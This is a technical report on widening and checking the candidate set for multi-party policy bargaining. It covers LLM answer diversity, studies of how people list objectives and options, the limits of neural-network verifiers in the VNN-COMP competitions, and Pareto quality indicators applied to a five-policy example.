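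In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace part of the repetition to the people who rate answers during training. In 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to prefer the more typical text. Training on such ratings raises the model's original probabilities to a power greater than 1 and then rescales them. If the power is 3, an answer that was twice as likely as an equally good alternative becomes eight times as likely. This would make an unusual policy rare even if the raters' only objection was that it was unfamiliar.

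### What increases variety

The easiest way to get more varied options is to ask for several answers at once. In *verbalized sampling*, the user asks the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each, and can limit the request to answers with a probability below 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues report that creative writing produced this way was 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as writing produced by asking directly, and that the method recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before training on human preferences. The stated probabilities reflect how common an answer is, so they shouldn't count for or against a policy.

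Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* that asking for all possible answers in one list produced a better set than asking for one answer at a time, but that quality fell as the list went on. Several short batches are therefore probably better than one long list, and Zhang and colleagues kept their batches small for this reason.

Rewording the request is less reliable. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternative prompts, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. By one measure, the answers' embeddings became three times as diverse. The most common idea's share of the answers that could be classified also fell, from 48 to about 34 per cent. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could have been chance. A builder who measures variety by embeddings may therefore see an improvement but still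 get the same few policies. It is safer to count how many candidates differ in what they would do and in what each party would get.

Using several models helps if the builder chooses them well. Liu and colleagues compared 18 models on everyday open-ended requests, allowing 50 answers per request. They added up the quality of the distinct answers and divided by the highest total that 50 answers could reach. (They call this "diversity coverage", but it doesn't measure how close a set comes to a Pareto frontier.)

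| Choice of model | Score |
|---|---|
| Best single model overall | 23.8% |
| Best two models overall, half the answers each | 23.8% |
| A trained program picks one model for each request | 26.3% |
| Best model for each request, chosen with hindsight | 33.0% |

Splitting the answers between the two models with the best averages gained nothing, which fits Jiang and colleagues' warning that similar models may add little to one another. The large gain came from knowing which model suited each request. For a single important decision, the builder can run every available model and pool the results instead of guessing which one is suitable, because the expense is small compared with the harm from a bad decision.

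The remedy closest to the task here is to write a separate prompt for each group of participants. On all three drug datasets in the PROSE experiments, using one prompt per cluster led to fewer violations than putting everyone's texts in a single prompt, but on Bowling Green it led to more (0.37 against 0.13). PROSE, which regroups people as it goes and keeps the statement with the most support, did better than both on every dataset. Separate prompts seem to help when the groups are right, but fixed clustering can produce the wrong groups.

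There is less evidence for other remedies. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model reason in different languages broadened its coverage of cultural knowledge and values, which could matter when the parties come from different countries. *CreativityNeuro* changes the model's weights, which reduced repetition by about 5 per cent in paragraph-length answers. A builder could also base each prompt on an objective, as in the ε-constraint method, but none of these experiments tested that.

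### Representation is not coverage

A slate can satisfy balanced justified representation and still be a bad set of options to choose from. If the slate in the running example, which has two parties and five policies, is limited to two statements, each party deserves one and must get its favourite. The only slate that qualifies is {a, e}, with outcomes (100, 10) and (10, 125). It represents both parties as well as possible but leaves out every compromise, so all three bargaining rules, with ties broken as before, choose e instead of c.

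A longer slate doesn't solve this. Once a and e are on it, neither party can complain, so the other places may go to anything, including copies. A slate of one isn't safe either, because {a} satisfies the property when no policy gives both parties more than 100. The procedure would do better than its guarantee here, because when it writes one statement for two people, it looks for the highest minimum and returns c.

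A slate can also include every view without being balanced. Boehmer and colleagues imagine nine people who hold one opinion and a tenth who holds the opposite. A slate with one equally long statement for each side includes both views, but it fails their test of balance, which would give the majority's opinion nine-tenths of the length budget. That test is reasonable for a summary of public opinion but irrelevant to a bargaining menu, because adding a second copy of an option doesn't change the outcome under the Nash rule.

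With 100 people and five statements, a group of 15 who all want the same policy is also too small to have a claim to a place for it on the slate, however strongly they feel. If that group is a party to a negotiation that uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the builder still needs the policy that is best for them.

A builder who works with texts should therefore use a representative slate as a source of each group's favourites and generate the compromises separately. The generative query can produce compromises if the builder names all the parties and sets r to their number. In the example, it returns c. With more than two parties, the builder can run the same query for each pair or larger coalition, and add floors to find options in the gaps between the results. The outputs of these queries most need checking, because Boehmer and colleagues found that GPT-4o's statements got worse when it had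 to write for many people with diverse opinions. Running each query several times on several models is a sensible precaution.

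## Getting people to list more options

People write the prompts for a language model, supply the objectives for a search and usually check the finished list for gaps, so an option that none of them thinks of can easily be left out. In experiments, people left out about half of the objectives they later said mattered, and they were poor at noticing what was missing from other people's lists. Changing how and when people are asked recovers some of what they miss.

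### How much people leave out

In the early 1980s, Charles Gettys and colleagues at the University of Oklahoma began measuring how many actions people can think of when they face a practical problem. Their journal article on the subject is *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation* (Engelmann and Gettys, 1983) describes an early experiment in which college students named 12 actions on average, with individual lists ranging from 2 to 35.

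Engelmann and Gettys then turned to people who knew the subject, asking 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting talented graduate students. Each student talked until the ideas ran out, continued at the experimenter's request until they ran out again, and then logged further ideas for a week. After about 90 minutes of work and a week to reflect, the average student had produced 26 distinct actions, about a seventh of the 180 that the group produced. Many of the missing ideas were minor, such as parking stickers, and most students had at least one idea of every broad kind. But two of the twelve never mentioned giving students more money, which the group rated as the best action.

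People also forget their *objectives*, the things they want from a decision, such as low cost or the freedom to change course later. This can lead to a worse choice even when every option is listed, because objectives determine what each option is worth. Suppose the second party in the running example remembers an objective that raises its utility for policy d from 80 to 95. The product of gains for d becomes 4,750, which exceeds c's 4,489, so the Nash rule now selects d.

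In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) ran three experiments with business students. The students listed their objectives for a decision of their own, such as choosing a summer internship. They then saw a master list of about 30 possible objectives, ticked the ones that mattered to them and marked which of these they had already listed.

| Decision | Participants | Objectives ticked | Already named | Missed |
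|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time business degree | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Weekend business degree | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In the second experiment, 35 per cent of participants initially failed to name the objective that they ranked first a week later. Participants in the third experiment were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think and were encouraged to consult others, but they did no better.

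The researchers think it unlikely that participants ticked some items just to look thorough, because the answers were anonymous and participants rated the objectives they had missed as important. On a scale from 1 to 9, the internship group gave those objectives 6.8 on average, close to the 7.4 for the ones they had named. To check that participants were paying attention, the researchers also included an objective that nobody had proposed, mentoring other employees, which scored 2.9.

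The same thing happened at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate was putting together from about a dozen firms it had bought. In the 1990s Keeney interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each about the company's objectives. Together they named 39, and they later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Individually, they had named an average of 14, with a range of 8 to 23. Three objectives, including being a good corporate citizen, came from one executive each.

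The published counts also show how much pooling helps. Three of these executives picked at random would together have named 28 of the 39 objectives on average, and six would have named 35. Both figures overstate how complete the pooled lists would be, because they ignore any objectives that none of the twelve executives thought of.

Bond and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't show that these omissions lead to worse decisions. They cite Paul Nutt, who found in 1998 that firms often judge their strategic options by too few criteria and make better decisions when they use more.

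### Why lists stop short

People miss objectives partly because they stay close to their first ideas. Remembering one objective makes similar ones easier to recall, while moving to a different kind takes effort. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, asked students why they had missed so many of their objectives for choosing a poster. Thinking too narrowly was the reason given in 49 per cent of the 78 usable answers, and not thinking hard enough in 36 per cent.

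The researchers also sorted the objectives from their earlier experiments into four categories. In one experiment, participants had named an average of 2.6 objectives in the category they covered best and 0.6 in the one they covered worst. The researchers calculated that these averages would have been 1.8 and 1.4 if people forgot objectives equally often in every category. Some of this gap would arise by chance, because the researchers chose each person's best and worst categories after seeing the lists. The gap still fits what the students said about themselves.

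People also stop listing options early and underestimate how many remain. In a second experiment, Engelmann and Gettys asked graduates and undergraduates what a foreign student could do if he had too little money to live on and the law barred him from taking a job. When participants said they had finished, the researchers asked how many reasonable actions remained. The undergraduates had thought of about three fewer main types of action than the graduates on average (4.9 against 8.0), but their median estimate of the number of actions remaining was only one higher (five against four).

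A list that someone else wrote creates a further problem because it looks complete. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with a diagram that sorts the reasons a car won't start into branches, such as faults in the ignition or the fuel system. One group of mechanics saw the full diagram, and another saw it without three of its main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 breakdowns belonged under each branch, including one for "all other problems".

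If the first group put 40 of the 100 cases under the three branches that the second group didn't see, the second group should have put 40 more cases under "all other problems". But Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". Adding detail to the tree made little difference, but splitting one branch into two made that branch seem more important.

People who review an AI's list may judge every listed option well and still give too little weight to the possibility that a better one is missing. If the list includes two versions of the same policy, they may also overrate that kind of policy.

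### Asking again

The easiest remedy is to ask for more after people think they have finished, but the wording matters. In 2010 Bond and colleagues asked 295 business students to list their objectives for an internship, and the students listed 6.4 on average. Each student then received one of six follow-up requests. The first simply asked them to review the list and add anything missing. The other five first explained that people usually list fewer than half of their important objectives at first and that most can add more with a little thought.

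| Follow-up request | Students who added any | Average number added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain review | 20% | 0.6 |
| Explanation, then "add any" | 88% | 2.8 |
| Explanation, then "add at least three" | 87% | 3.1 |
| Explanation, then "add at least six" | 94% | 3.9 |
| Explanation, then "add at least nine" | 87% | 4.9 |
| Explanation and four categories to consider | 81% | 3.6 |

The explanation made the largest difference. Asking for a specific number of objectives helped further, even though most students fell short of the higher targets. Students rated the added objectives almost as highly as their original ones (7.2 against 7.3 out of 9), so the additions were worth including. Bond and colleagues suggest aiming to double the length of the first list.

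Extra time alone seems to help less. In Engelmann and Gettys's study of the psychology department, students produced only 2.3 more ideas each in the extra week, compared with 30 in the first session, though by then they had already run out of ideas twice.

Categories can help too, but their timing matters. Twenty doctoral students listed an average of 7.3 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic, then added 4.5 more when they worked through headings such as "personal objectives after graduating". In another experiment, people who were given headings from the start listed more objectives than an unaided group (12.7 against 9.2) but missed just as many from the master list, 7.9 in both groups. The headings apparently led them to describe the same concerns in more detail, so a builder shouldn't assume that a longer list is more complete.

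Giving people examples worked less well. A third group in that experiment started with four sample objectives. After adjusting for the samples, its members listed about as many objectives as the unaided group, and they missed an average of 10.8 objectives from the master list. Bond and colleagues suggest that the samples may have fixed people's attention on those objectives.

### Starting from objectives

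People can use their objectives as prompts for finding options. Suppose a region is short of water and somebody suggests a dam. A group that starts from the dam will probably discuss where to put it and how high to build it. If the group instead starts from the objective of having enough water in dry years, it may think of repairing leaks or buying water from a neighbouring region. The objective of protecting the valley's farms might lead it to consider storing water underground. Options that serve a single objective also show what each party could hope for, which is an input to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

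In *Creating More and Better Alternatives for Decisions Using Objectives*, Siebert and Keeney (2015) ran five studies of this stage, comparing different prompts on decisions that mattered personally to the participants. Bond and colleagues also cite a 1999 study by Orfelio Leon, in which people who started from their values formed a fuller picture of the decision than people who started from the available options.

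The order of the two tasks matters because an objective missing from the list can't prompt anyone to think of options. If the farmers' representative forgets to mention the valley, nobody will look for a way to protect it. However, the gains in the table above are for objectives, and the same requests may not increase the number of options by the same amount.

### When to show people the AI's list

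An AI's list resembles two of the aids that Bond and colleagues tested, though none of these experiments involved an AI. If people see the list before writing their own, it works like the sample objectives, which didn't help and may have done harm. If they see it afterwards, it works like the master list, which roughly doubled the number of relevant objectives people had. This suggests that people should write their own list before looking at the AI's.

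AI-generated lists could also reduce the benefit of pooling. The Seagate executives' combined list was long because their individual lists differed. Parties who all start from one model's list, or from similar models' lists, will probably produce lists that differ less. Suppose ten people each write six options and produce 40 different ones between them. If an AI instead gives all ten the same list of ten options and each person adds one, each person has eleven options and can reasonably feel that the AI helped, but the group has at most 20 different options.

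A builder can test whether seeing the AI's list first affects how many options people think of. Half the participants write their own options before they see the list and half afterwards, and the builder compares the number of different options each half produces. To test whether reviewers notice gaps, the builder can remove a few options known to be good, ask the reviewers what is missing and count how many of the removed options they name. If they name none, their approval of the real list is weak evidence that it is complete.

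### Experts and people with a stake

Most of these participants were students, and parties to a negotiation may know more and care more. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reports that people who knew more about a subject were more accurate when given an incomplete fault tree, though they still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches.

It is less clear that knowledge helps people generate options. The graduate students did very well on the problem about their own department, but they also beat the undergraduates by a wide margin on the problem of the student without money, where they had no special expertise. They scored nearly twice as high as the undergraduates on a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. Engelmann and Gettys therefore suspect that a general talent for producing varied ideas explains more than expertise does, though they call the question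 unsettled. They also cite experiments in which car mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as bad as non-experts at listing possible explanations. A party that can send several people should probably include someone good at producing varied ideas as well as those who know the subject best.

Caring about the result doesn't seem to be enough either. The internship students and the Seagate executives had plenty at stake, and in an earlier Oklahoma experiment, substantial payments didn't improve the number or quality of the actions people named. In a negotiation, having a stake can also lead a party to hold back a compromise, a problem that didn't arise in these experiments.

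### A procedure for several parties

A builder can combine these findings as follows:

1. Each party lists its objectives alone, before it sees any other list, including the AI's.
2. The builder explains that people usually miss about half, and asks each party to double its list. Headings such as short term and long term can help at this point.
3. The builder combines the lists, merges duplicates and sends the result to every party. Each party ticks the objectives that also matter to it and checks that none of its own has disappeared.
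4. Each party, again working alone, writes options for one objective at a time. It then writes options for pairs of objectives that come from different parties.
5. The builder asks for a definite number of further options after the parties say they have finished.
6. The parties see the combined options and the AI's list, and add whatever these bring to mind. Everything goes into the candidate set.

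The first three steps largely follow Bond and colleagues' advice to public agencies. They recommend that people work alone first, because discussion can draw them away from their own ideas towards other people's. When a group meets, they suggest that members take turns reading out one objective at a time, so that everyone can see their own contribution added to the list.

The pairs in step 4 are an untested addition. Options written for a single objective tend to be like a and e in the running example, excellent for one party and poor for the other, while pairs direct attention to compromises such as c. Using pairs also makes it harder for a party to gain by withholding a compromise, because every party is looking for one. With ten parties and one main objective each, there are 45 pairs, so the builder may have to divide them among the parties, giving each pair to at least two.

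## Keeping the verifier from skewing the set

Only options that the verifier passes can win, however many the proposer and the parties suggest. A verifier that never passes an unsafe policy can still change the result by failing to pass safe ones. Suppose all five policies in the running example are safe, but the verifier runs out of time before passing c. The Nash rule then chooses b and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule chooses d (see the earlier removal table), even though every safety certificate is correct.

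### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier can report a policy as proved, refuted or undecided. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) uses these results to define two properties. A verifier is *sound* if every policy it reports as proved meets the specification. It is *complete* if it never returns "undecided" and refutes only policies that break the specification. Unsoundness exposes the parties to unsafe policies, while incompleteness leaves them with fewer safe policies to choose from.

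Some verifiers return "refuted" when a rough calculation merely fails to rule out harm. A builder should therefore accept a refutation only if it comes with a *counterexample*, a specific starting condition under which the policy breaks the specification, and should count the rest as undecided. However, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that some counterexamples broke a specification on one computer but not on another, because the machines rounded numbers differently. A counterexample is therefore worth replaying on the hardware that will run the policy.

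*Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls a verifier complete if it always reaches an answer in a finite amount of time, however long that is. Even a complete verifier will therefore leave some policies undecided when there is a deadline.

### Why verifiers fail to decide

Many verifiers save time by *over-approximation*. They calculate a range that is certain to contain everything a policy can do, but may also contain things it can't do. If the whole range is safe, so is the policy. If part of the range is unsafe, the policy may still be safe, and *FAME* (2026) calls this result a "don't know" state.

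Suppose between 0 and 1 unit of water flows into a reservoir each hour, and a policy always releases exactly as much as flows in. The water level never changes, so the policy meets a specification that allows a change of at most 0.1 units an hour. But a verifier that treats inflow and outflow as separate ranges computes a possible change of anywhere from −1 to 1, so it can't prove the policy safe.

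The verifier can solve this by checking inflows from 0 to 0.1, then from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on. The change in each of the ten cases stays between −0.1 and 0.1, which completes the proof. This technique is called *branch and bound*, and its drawback is the number of cases. If a policy depends on six measurements and the verifier splits each into ten ranges, it has a million cases to check. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) notes that exact verification of common kinds of neural network is NP-complete, so time limits are unavoidable.

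How hard a policy is to verify depends on its form as well as what it does. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative and pass on a positive input unchanged. If a unit's input always stays on the same side of zero, the verifier can treat the unit as a linear function. Otherwise it must approximate the unit or split it into two cases. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of test problems called Relusplitter that isolates this effect. Its designers rewrite a network so that more of its units can receive inputs on either side of zero, which makes the network harder to verify without changing what it computes.

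Some verifiers can't process certain policies. Bright, one of the 2026 entrants, supports only two types of network layer, combined with the units just described.

### How often it happens

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 cases, each consisting of a network, a property to check and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of them correctly, got one wrong and left 208 (about 6 per cent) undecided. PyRAT, which came third, left 694 (about 21 per cent) undecided. The table gives the totals and the results for a few of the 24 groups of cases.

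| Cases | Number | Decided by α,β-CROWN | Decided by PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 186 | 186 | 186 |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 8 |
| Image classifiers, mid-sized (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 119 |
| Image classifiers, small vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 70 |
| Image classifiers, chosen to include hard proofs | 60 | 38 | 16 |
| Whole main track | 3,373 | 3,164 | 2,679 |

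The choice of verifier made a large difference for the drone controller. The property was true in 68 of the 80 cases, and α,β-CROWN proved all 68. PyRAT decided only eight cases, all of them refutations, so a builder who used only PyRAT would have found some unsafe cases but could not have confirmed that any case was safe.

The competition's results don't show what share of real policies would be left undecided. Several groups of cases deliberately leave out easy ones, which raises the figures, and the time limits are short (100 seconds for the vision transformers). On the other hand, those transformers have only two or three layers. Sasaki and colleagues, who report on a companion contest in 2026, also note that this competition focuses on single passes through a network. A policy usually runs in a loop, where each action changes what the network sees next, and approximation errors can build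 up.

Less selective figures come from an earlier stage. Before choosing the 60 hard cases, their designer ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. About 5 per cent of the 60,000 runs timed out, but the share ranged from 1.3 to 14.3 per cent across the networks.

The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they count a case as "decided correctly" when a tool claims a proof and no other tool finds a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer cases, 77 more than the winner. No other tool refuted them, but the set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples and warn that it may not expose unsound tools. The organisers marked ACT wrong ten times on other cases, so its perfect score here is somewhat suspect.

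Undecided cases can become decidable as tools improve. When researchers first studied the collision-avoidance networks, some proofs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools decided all 186 cases with a limit of about two minutes per case.

### Why the losses may not be random

If verifiers lost policies at random, the harm would usually be small. Suppose the search finds three policies close to c, and each has an independent 6 per cent chance of remaining undecided. The chance of losing all three is about 1 in 4,600. But policies with similar outcomes often come from the same training method and have a similar form, so the verifier may well time out on all of them.

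Compromises may also be harder to verify than one-sided policies. This is a hypothesis, but it has a plausible mechanism. A one-sided policy for a reservoir can be as simple as keeping the gate shut. A compromise might release water to the farms in dry weeks unless the city's reserve is low, and make up the difference later. Each condition adds cases for the verifier to check separately. A compromise also tends to balance one quantity against another, which over-approximation handles badly, as the matched inflow and outflow showed. The hypothesis won't hold everywhere, since "give each side half" is a simple compromise, and a policy that maximizes one party's benefit can be very complicated.

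The competition offers indirect support, because its figures show that a verifier can score one network above another for reasons unrelated to safety. Two of the six classifiers differ mainly in width. The wider one identified more of the original images correctly (85.4 per cent against 83.5), but α,β-CROWN proved its answer stable under small changes for fewer images (60.3 per cent against 66.0). The verifier also timed out more often on the wider network (14.3 per cent of runs against 6.6). If every timed-out case were in fact stable, the ranking would reverse, with the wider network ahead at 74.6 per cent against 72.6. Extra width raised timeouts from 2.4 to 4.0 per cent in one of the other two pairs and made almost no difference in the other. None of these networks is a compromise between parties, so a builder has to test the hypothesis on their own candidates.

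The bias can also start before any finished policy reaches the verifier. In davidad's original plan, part of the verification happens during training. If training discards whatever the verifier can't handle, the search will shift towards policies that are easy to prove safe, and a compromise such as c may never appear among the candidates. The builder should keep records of the policies dropped during training too, or at least run some searches without the verifier and see whether they find different outcomes.

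### What the builder should do

The builder needs to log every candidate, including the rejected ones. Each entry should give the policy's outcome vector, size and type, the verifier and its version, the time allowed, the verdict and its cause, and the counterexample if the policy was refuted. The outcome vectors take some planning, because the builder must calculate utilities for every candidate, not only the verified ones, to measure how much utility each party lost because of the verifier.

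Recording the cause of a failure matters because different failures need different remedies. The competition gives zero points for a timeout, a crash or an "unknown", which is fine for ranking tools, but a builder needs to know which of these occurred.

| Cause of the undecided verdict | What to try |
|---|---|
| Out of time | A longer limit, or a faster verifier |
| Range too wide to prove anything | A tighter approximation, or more splitting |
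| Crash or unsupported form | Converting the policy, or another verifier |
| Refuted, but no counterexample that replays | A direct search for a counterexample |

The builder can use the log to compare the outcomes of undecided and proved candidates. One way is to calculate what share of its best gain each party gets from a candidate, then sort all candidates by the smallest share, which is low for one-sided policies and high for balanced ones. If 4 of the 200 most one-sided candidates are undecided, compared with 50 of the 200 most balanced, the verifier is removing compromises at 12.5 times the rate of one-sided policies. The builder should also check whether the undecided policies favour one party. With only five candidates, as in the running example, such a comparison shows very little, so the builder has to look at each undecided policy individually.

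The builder should next rerun the undecided policies that could change the result. Under the Nash rule, these are the ones with a larger product of gains than the best proved policy. If c, d and e are all undecided, b leads with 4,400, and only c, with 4,489, is worth rerunning. When several undecided policies beat the leader, the builder should start with the largest product and stop at the first proof, since none of the rest could win. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, an undecided policy can affect the result without winning, as e does in the removal table, so the builder should also rerun any that would raise some party's best gain.

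If more time doesn't help, the builder can ask the proposer for a simpler policy with nearly the same outcome. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained decision trees, which choose actions by checking a series of simple conditions, to imitate neural networks. In three small tasks, including a version of the video game Pong and balancing a pole on a cart, the trees performed as well as the networks, and the researchers could prove properties such as their stability. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) simplify trees one edit at a time. They rerun the policy after each edit and keep the edit only if performance passes a test for being no worse, within a margin.

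With several parties, the builder has to run that test separately on each party's utility, because an average could hide a loss to one of them. Even a margin of 1.5 per cent can be too large. Suppose a simpler version of c gives both parties 66 instead of 67, a loss of about 1.5 per cent each. Its product is 4,356, which is less than b's 4,400, so b still wins under the Nash rule. A version that gives (65, 68) has a product of 4,420 and beats b. The builder should therefore tell the proposer which score the simpler policy has to beat.

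The builder should report the result with and without the undecided policies. In the example, the builder would tell the parties that the Nash rule chose b but would have chosen c if the verifier had proved c safe. They would also learn that c would have given the first party 67 instead of 80 and the second party 67 instead of 55. The builder should also report how long the verifier ran on c and why it stopped.

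### Should an unproved policy count at all?

A policy that nobody can verify has no place on the menu of policies to deploy. The gatekeeper is meant to keep out policies without a proof, and c being a better compromise is no evidence that it is safe. The procedure above does not allow the parties to adopt c while it is undecided. But it doesn't follow that the parties lose nothing when c is left off the menu.

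But an undecided verdict depends on the verifier, the time limit and the form of the policy, as well as on the policy's behaviour. If another day of computing might prove c safe, the second party has good reason to request that day, but it can do so only if it knows c exists. The parties may also prefer to wait for better tools before making a decision that is hard to reverse.

A stronger version of the objection is that once the parties know what c would give them, those who would gain may press the builder to weaken the specification or accept tests in place of a proof. That risk is real, and the best protection is to fix the specification and the rule for granting extra time before anyone sees the verdicts. The rule should depend only on whether a policy could change the result, so that no party can get extra attempts for its favourite by pressing for them.

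Repeated attempts at verification can let an unsafe policy through, because real verifiers have bugs. A sound verifier would never pass an unsafe policy, however long it ran. *SoundnessBench* (2024) reports that some tools claimed to have verified properties that had planted counterexamples. In 2026, α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer in the competition's main track came on a set of cases of this type. A builder who tries five verifiers until one accepts the policy has five chances of hitting such a bug. When a rerun produces a proof, a separate program should check it before the policy is added to the menu. That requires a verifier that outputs its proofs, which the competition doesn't yet require, although Ladner and colleagues list it as a long-term goal.

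Simple policies may also be preferable even when a complicated one is safe, because people can understand and supervise them more easily. Parties who think so can write a limit on complexity into the specification or include simplicity in their utilities. They can then debate how much of the second party's gain to give up for simplicity, which they can't do if a 100-second time limit has already excluded the complicated policy.

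## Measuring how well the set covers the frontier

After the verifier finishes, the builder has a list of outcome vectors and needs to know how well it covers the frontier. A *quality indicator* reduces this list to a single number. *Analyzing Dominance Move (MIP-DoM) Indicator for Multi- and Many-objective Optimization* (2020) cites a survey that lists 100 of them. Most measure one or more of four things: how close the options are to the frontier, how far along it they extend, how evenly they are spaced, and how many there are. The standard indicators do not depend on the bargaining rule. In the running example, c is the only policy whose absence changes the Nash choice, yet four of the five indicators described below rate its loss as the least serious or tied for least serious.

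Indicators are also easy to use for things they don't measure. *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) found that some researchers had compared sets only by their closeness to the frontier, although fifty copies of b would get a perfect score on that test. Others had used a measure of even spacing to judge how far the options extend.

### Five indicators

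*An Analysis of Quality Indicators Using Approximated Optimal Distributions* (Tanabe and Ishibuchi, 2020) defines these indicators for values where lower is better. The versions below are for utilities, where higher is better. A is the set being scored, R is the true frontier or a stand-in for it, and rᵢ and xᵢ are party i's utilities from options r and x.

The *hypervolume* is the size of the region between a reference point q and the options in A:

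*HV(A) = volume of all points z such that, for some x in A, qᵢ ≤ zᵢ ≤ xᵢ for every party i.*

For two parties, the hypervolume is an area. With q at (0, 0), the area under the five policies splits into horizontal strips of 100 × 10, 80 × 45, 67 × 12, 50 × 13 and 10 × 45, which add up to 6,504. A larger hypervolume is better. The time needed to compute it grows exponentially with the number of parties.

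The *inverted generational distance* (IGD) is the average distance from a frontier option to the nearest option in A:

*IGD(A) = average over r in R of the smallest √(Σᵢ (rᵢ − xᵢ)²) over x in A.*

This formula counts every difference as distance, even where x is better than r for some party. A variant, IGD+, counts only shortfalls by replacing rᵢ − xᵢ with max(rᵢ − xᵢ, 0). Lower values are better for both.

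The *additive ε-indicator* is the coverage error from the first section, written as a formula:

*ε(A) = max over r in R of [min over x in A of (max over i of (rᵢ − xᵢ))].*

For each frontier option, the additive epsilon indicator finds the substitute in the set whose worst shortfall for any party is smallest, then reports the largest of those shortfalls. Using ratios instead of differences gives the share-of-gain error used in the earlier guarantees for the three bargaining rules. An average such as inverted generational distance (IGD) supports no such guarantee, because it can be small even when one frontier option has no good substitute.

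*Generalised spread* measures how evenly the options are spaced and whether they reach the ends of the frontier:

*Δ(A) = (E + Σ |d(x) − D|) / (E + D × (|A| − n)).*

In this formula, d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest other option in A, D is the average of these distances, and n is the number of parties. E is the sum of the distances from each party's best frontier option to the nearest other option in A. Lower values are better.

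### When one set is clearly better

Set A dominates set B if, for every option in B, A has one that is at least as good for every party, and the reverse is not true. An indicator should then give A the better score, but IGD sometimes fails to. A set containing only policy a, with outcome (100, 10), has an IGD of 69.4. If the first party's utility drops from 100 to 80 and nobody gains, the IGD improves to 66.9, because (80, 10) is nearer to the other four policies. IGD+ correctly worsens from 57.4 to 61.4.

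| Indicator | Needs the true frontier? | Gives the dominating set the better score? | Choices that affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | No | Always, if every option beats the reference point for every party | Reference point |
| IGD | Yes | Not always | Units, and which frontier options are in R |
| IGD+ | Yes | Yes, or a tie | Units, and which frontier options are in R |
| Additive ε | Yes | Yes, or a tie | Units |
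| Generalised spread | Only each party's best option | Not always | Units |

Two sets can have the same ε even when one lacks an option that the other includes. If e is missing, ε is 45 whether or not a is also missing, because e leaves the larger gap. In 2020, Tanabe and Ishibuchi described the hypervolume as the only known indicator that always gives a strictly better score to the dominating set. *Quality Indicators for Preference-based Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Using a Reference Point* (Tanabe and Li, 2023) reports that combining the hypervolume with other indicators can produce new ones with the same property.

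### Scores for the running example

The table shows each indicator's value when one policy is missing. R is the full five-policy frontier, and the hypervolume's reference point is (0, 0).

| Missing | Hypervolume | IGD | IGD+ | Additive ε | Generalised spread | Nash choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6,504 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 | c |
| a | 6,304 | 9.8 | 4.0 | 20 | 1.02 | c |
| b | 5,919 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 13 | 0.99 | c |
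| c | 6,300 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 12 | 0.69 | **b** |
| d | 5,984 | 4.3 | 2.6 | 13 | 1.06 | c |
| e | 6,054 | 12.0 | 9.0 | 45 | 0.95 | c |

Losing c lowers the hypervolume by 204 and losing a lowers it by 200, so the two losses look almost equal. The ε-indicator is 12 without c and 20 without a, so it ranks losing a as worse, even though that loss doesn't affect the Nash choice. Both indicators depend on how well the remaining options can replace the missing one, and c has close neighbours on both sides. Whether c is the Nash choice depends on its product of gains, which neither indicator uses.

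The ε-indicator gives a better warning of changes in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule's choice. Losing a, c or e changes that choice, and the indicator is largest when e or a is lost. But it is smallest when c is lost.

Generalised spread improves when c is removed, because the remaining gaps are more equal. A builder who shortened the list by deleting whichever policy improved this score most would delete the Nash choice first. Even spacing isn't a reliable goal for the other indicators either. Tanabe and Ishibuchi searched for the best sets under nine indicators on eight types of three-objective frontier. The best set was often not evenly spaced, and its arrangement depended on both the indicator and the frontier. They also cite earlier work in which the set with the best IGD had no options on the edges of the frontier, where the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule needs each party's best option.

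### Reference points and units

The hypervolume's reference point affects how much the ends of the frontier count. Losing c reduces the hypervolume by 204 wherever the reference point lies, as long as it is low enough, because the area that only c covers is a rectangle bounded by its neighbours. The area that only a covers extends down to the reference point, so losing a reduces the hypervolume by 200 with the point at (0, 0), by 220 at (0, −1) and by 2,200 at (0, −100). Moving the point from (0, 0) to (0, −1) therefore makes losing a look worse than losing c. *Analyzing Dominance Move* limits the reference point's effect to incomparable sets, which indicates that such a reversal is possible only when neither set dominates the other.

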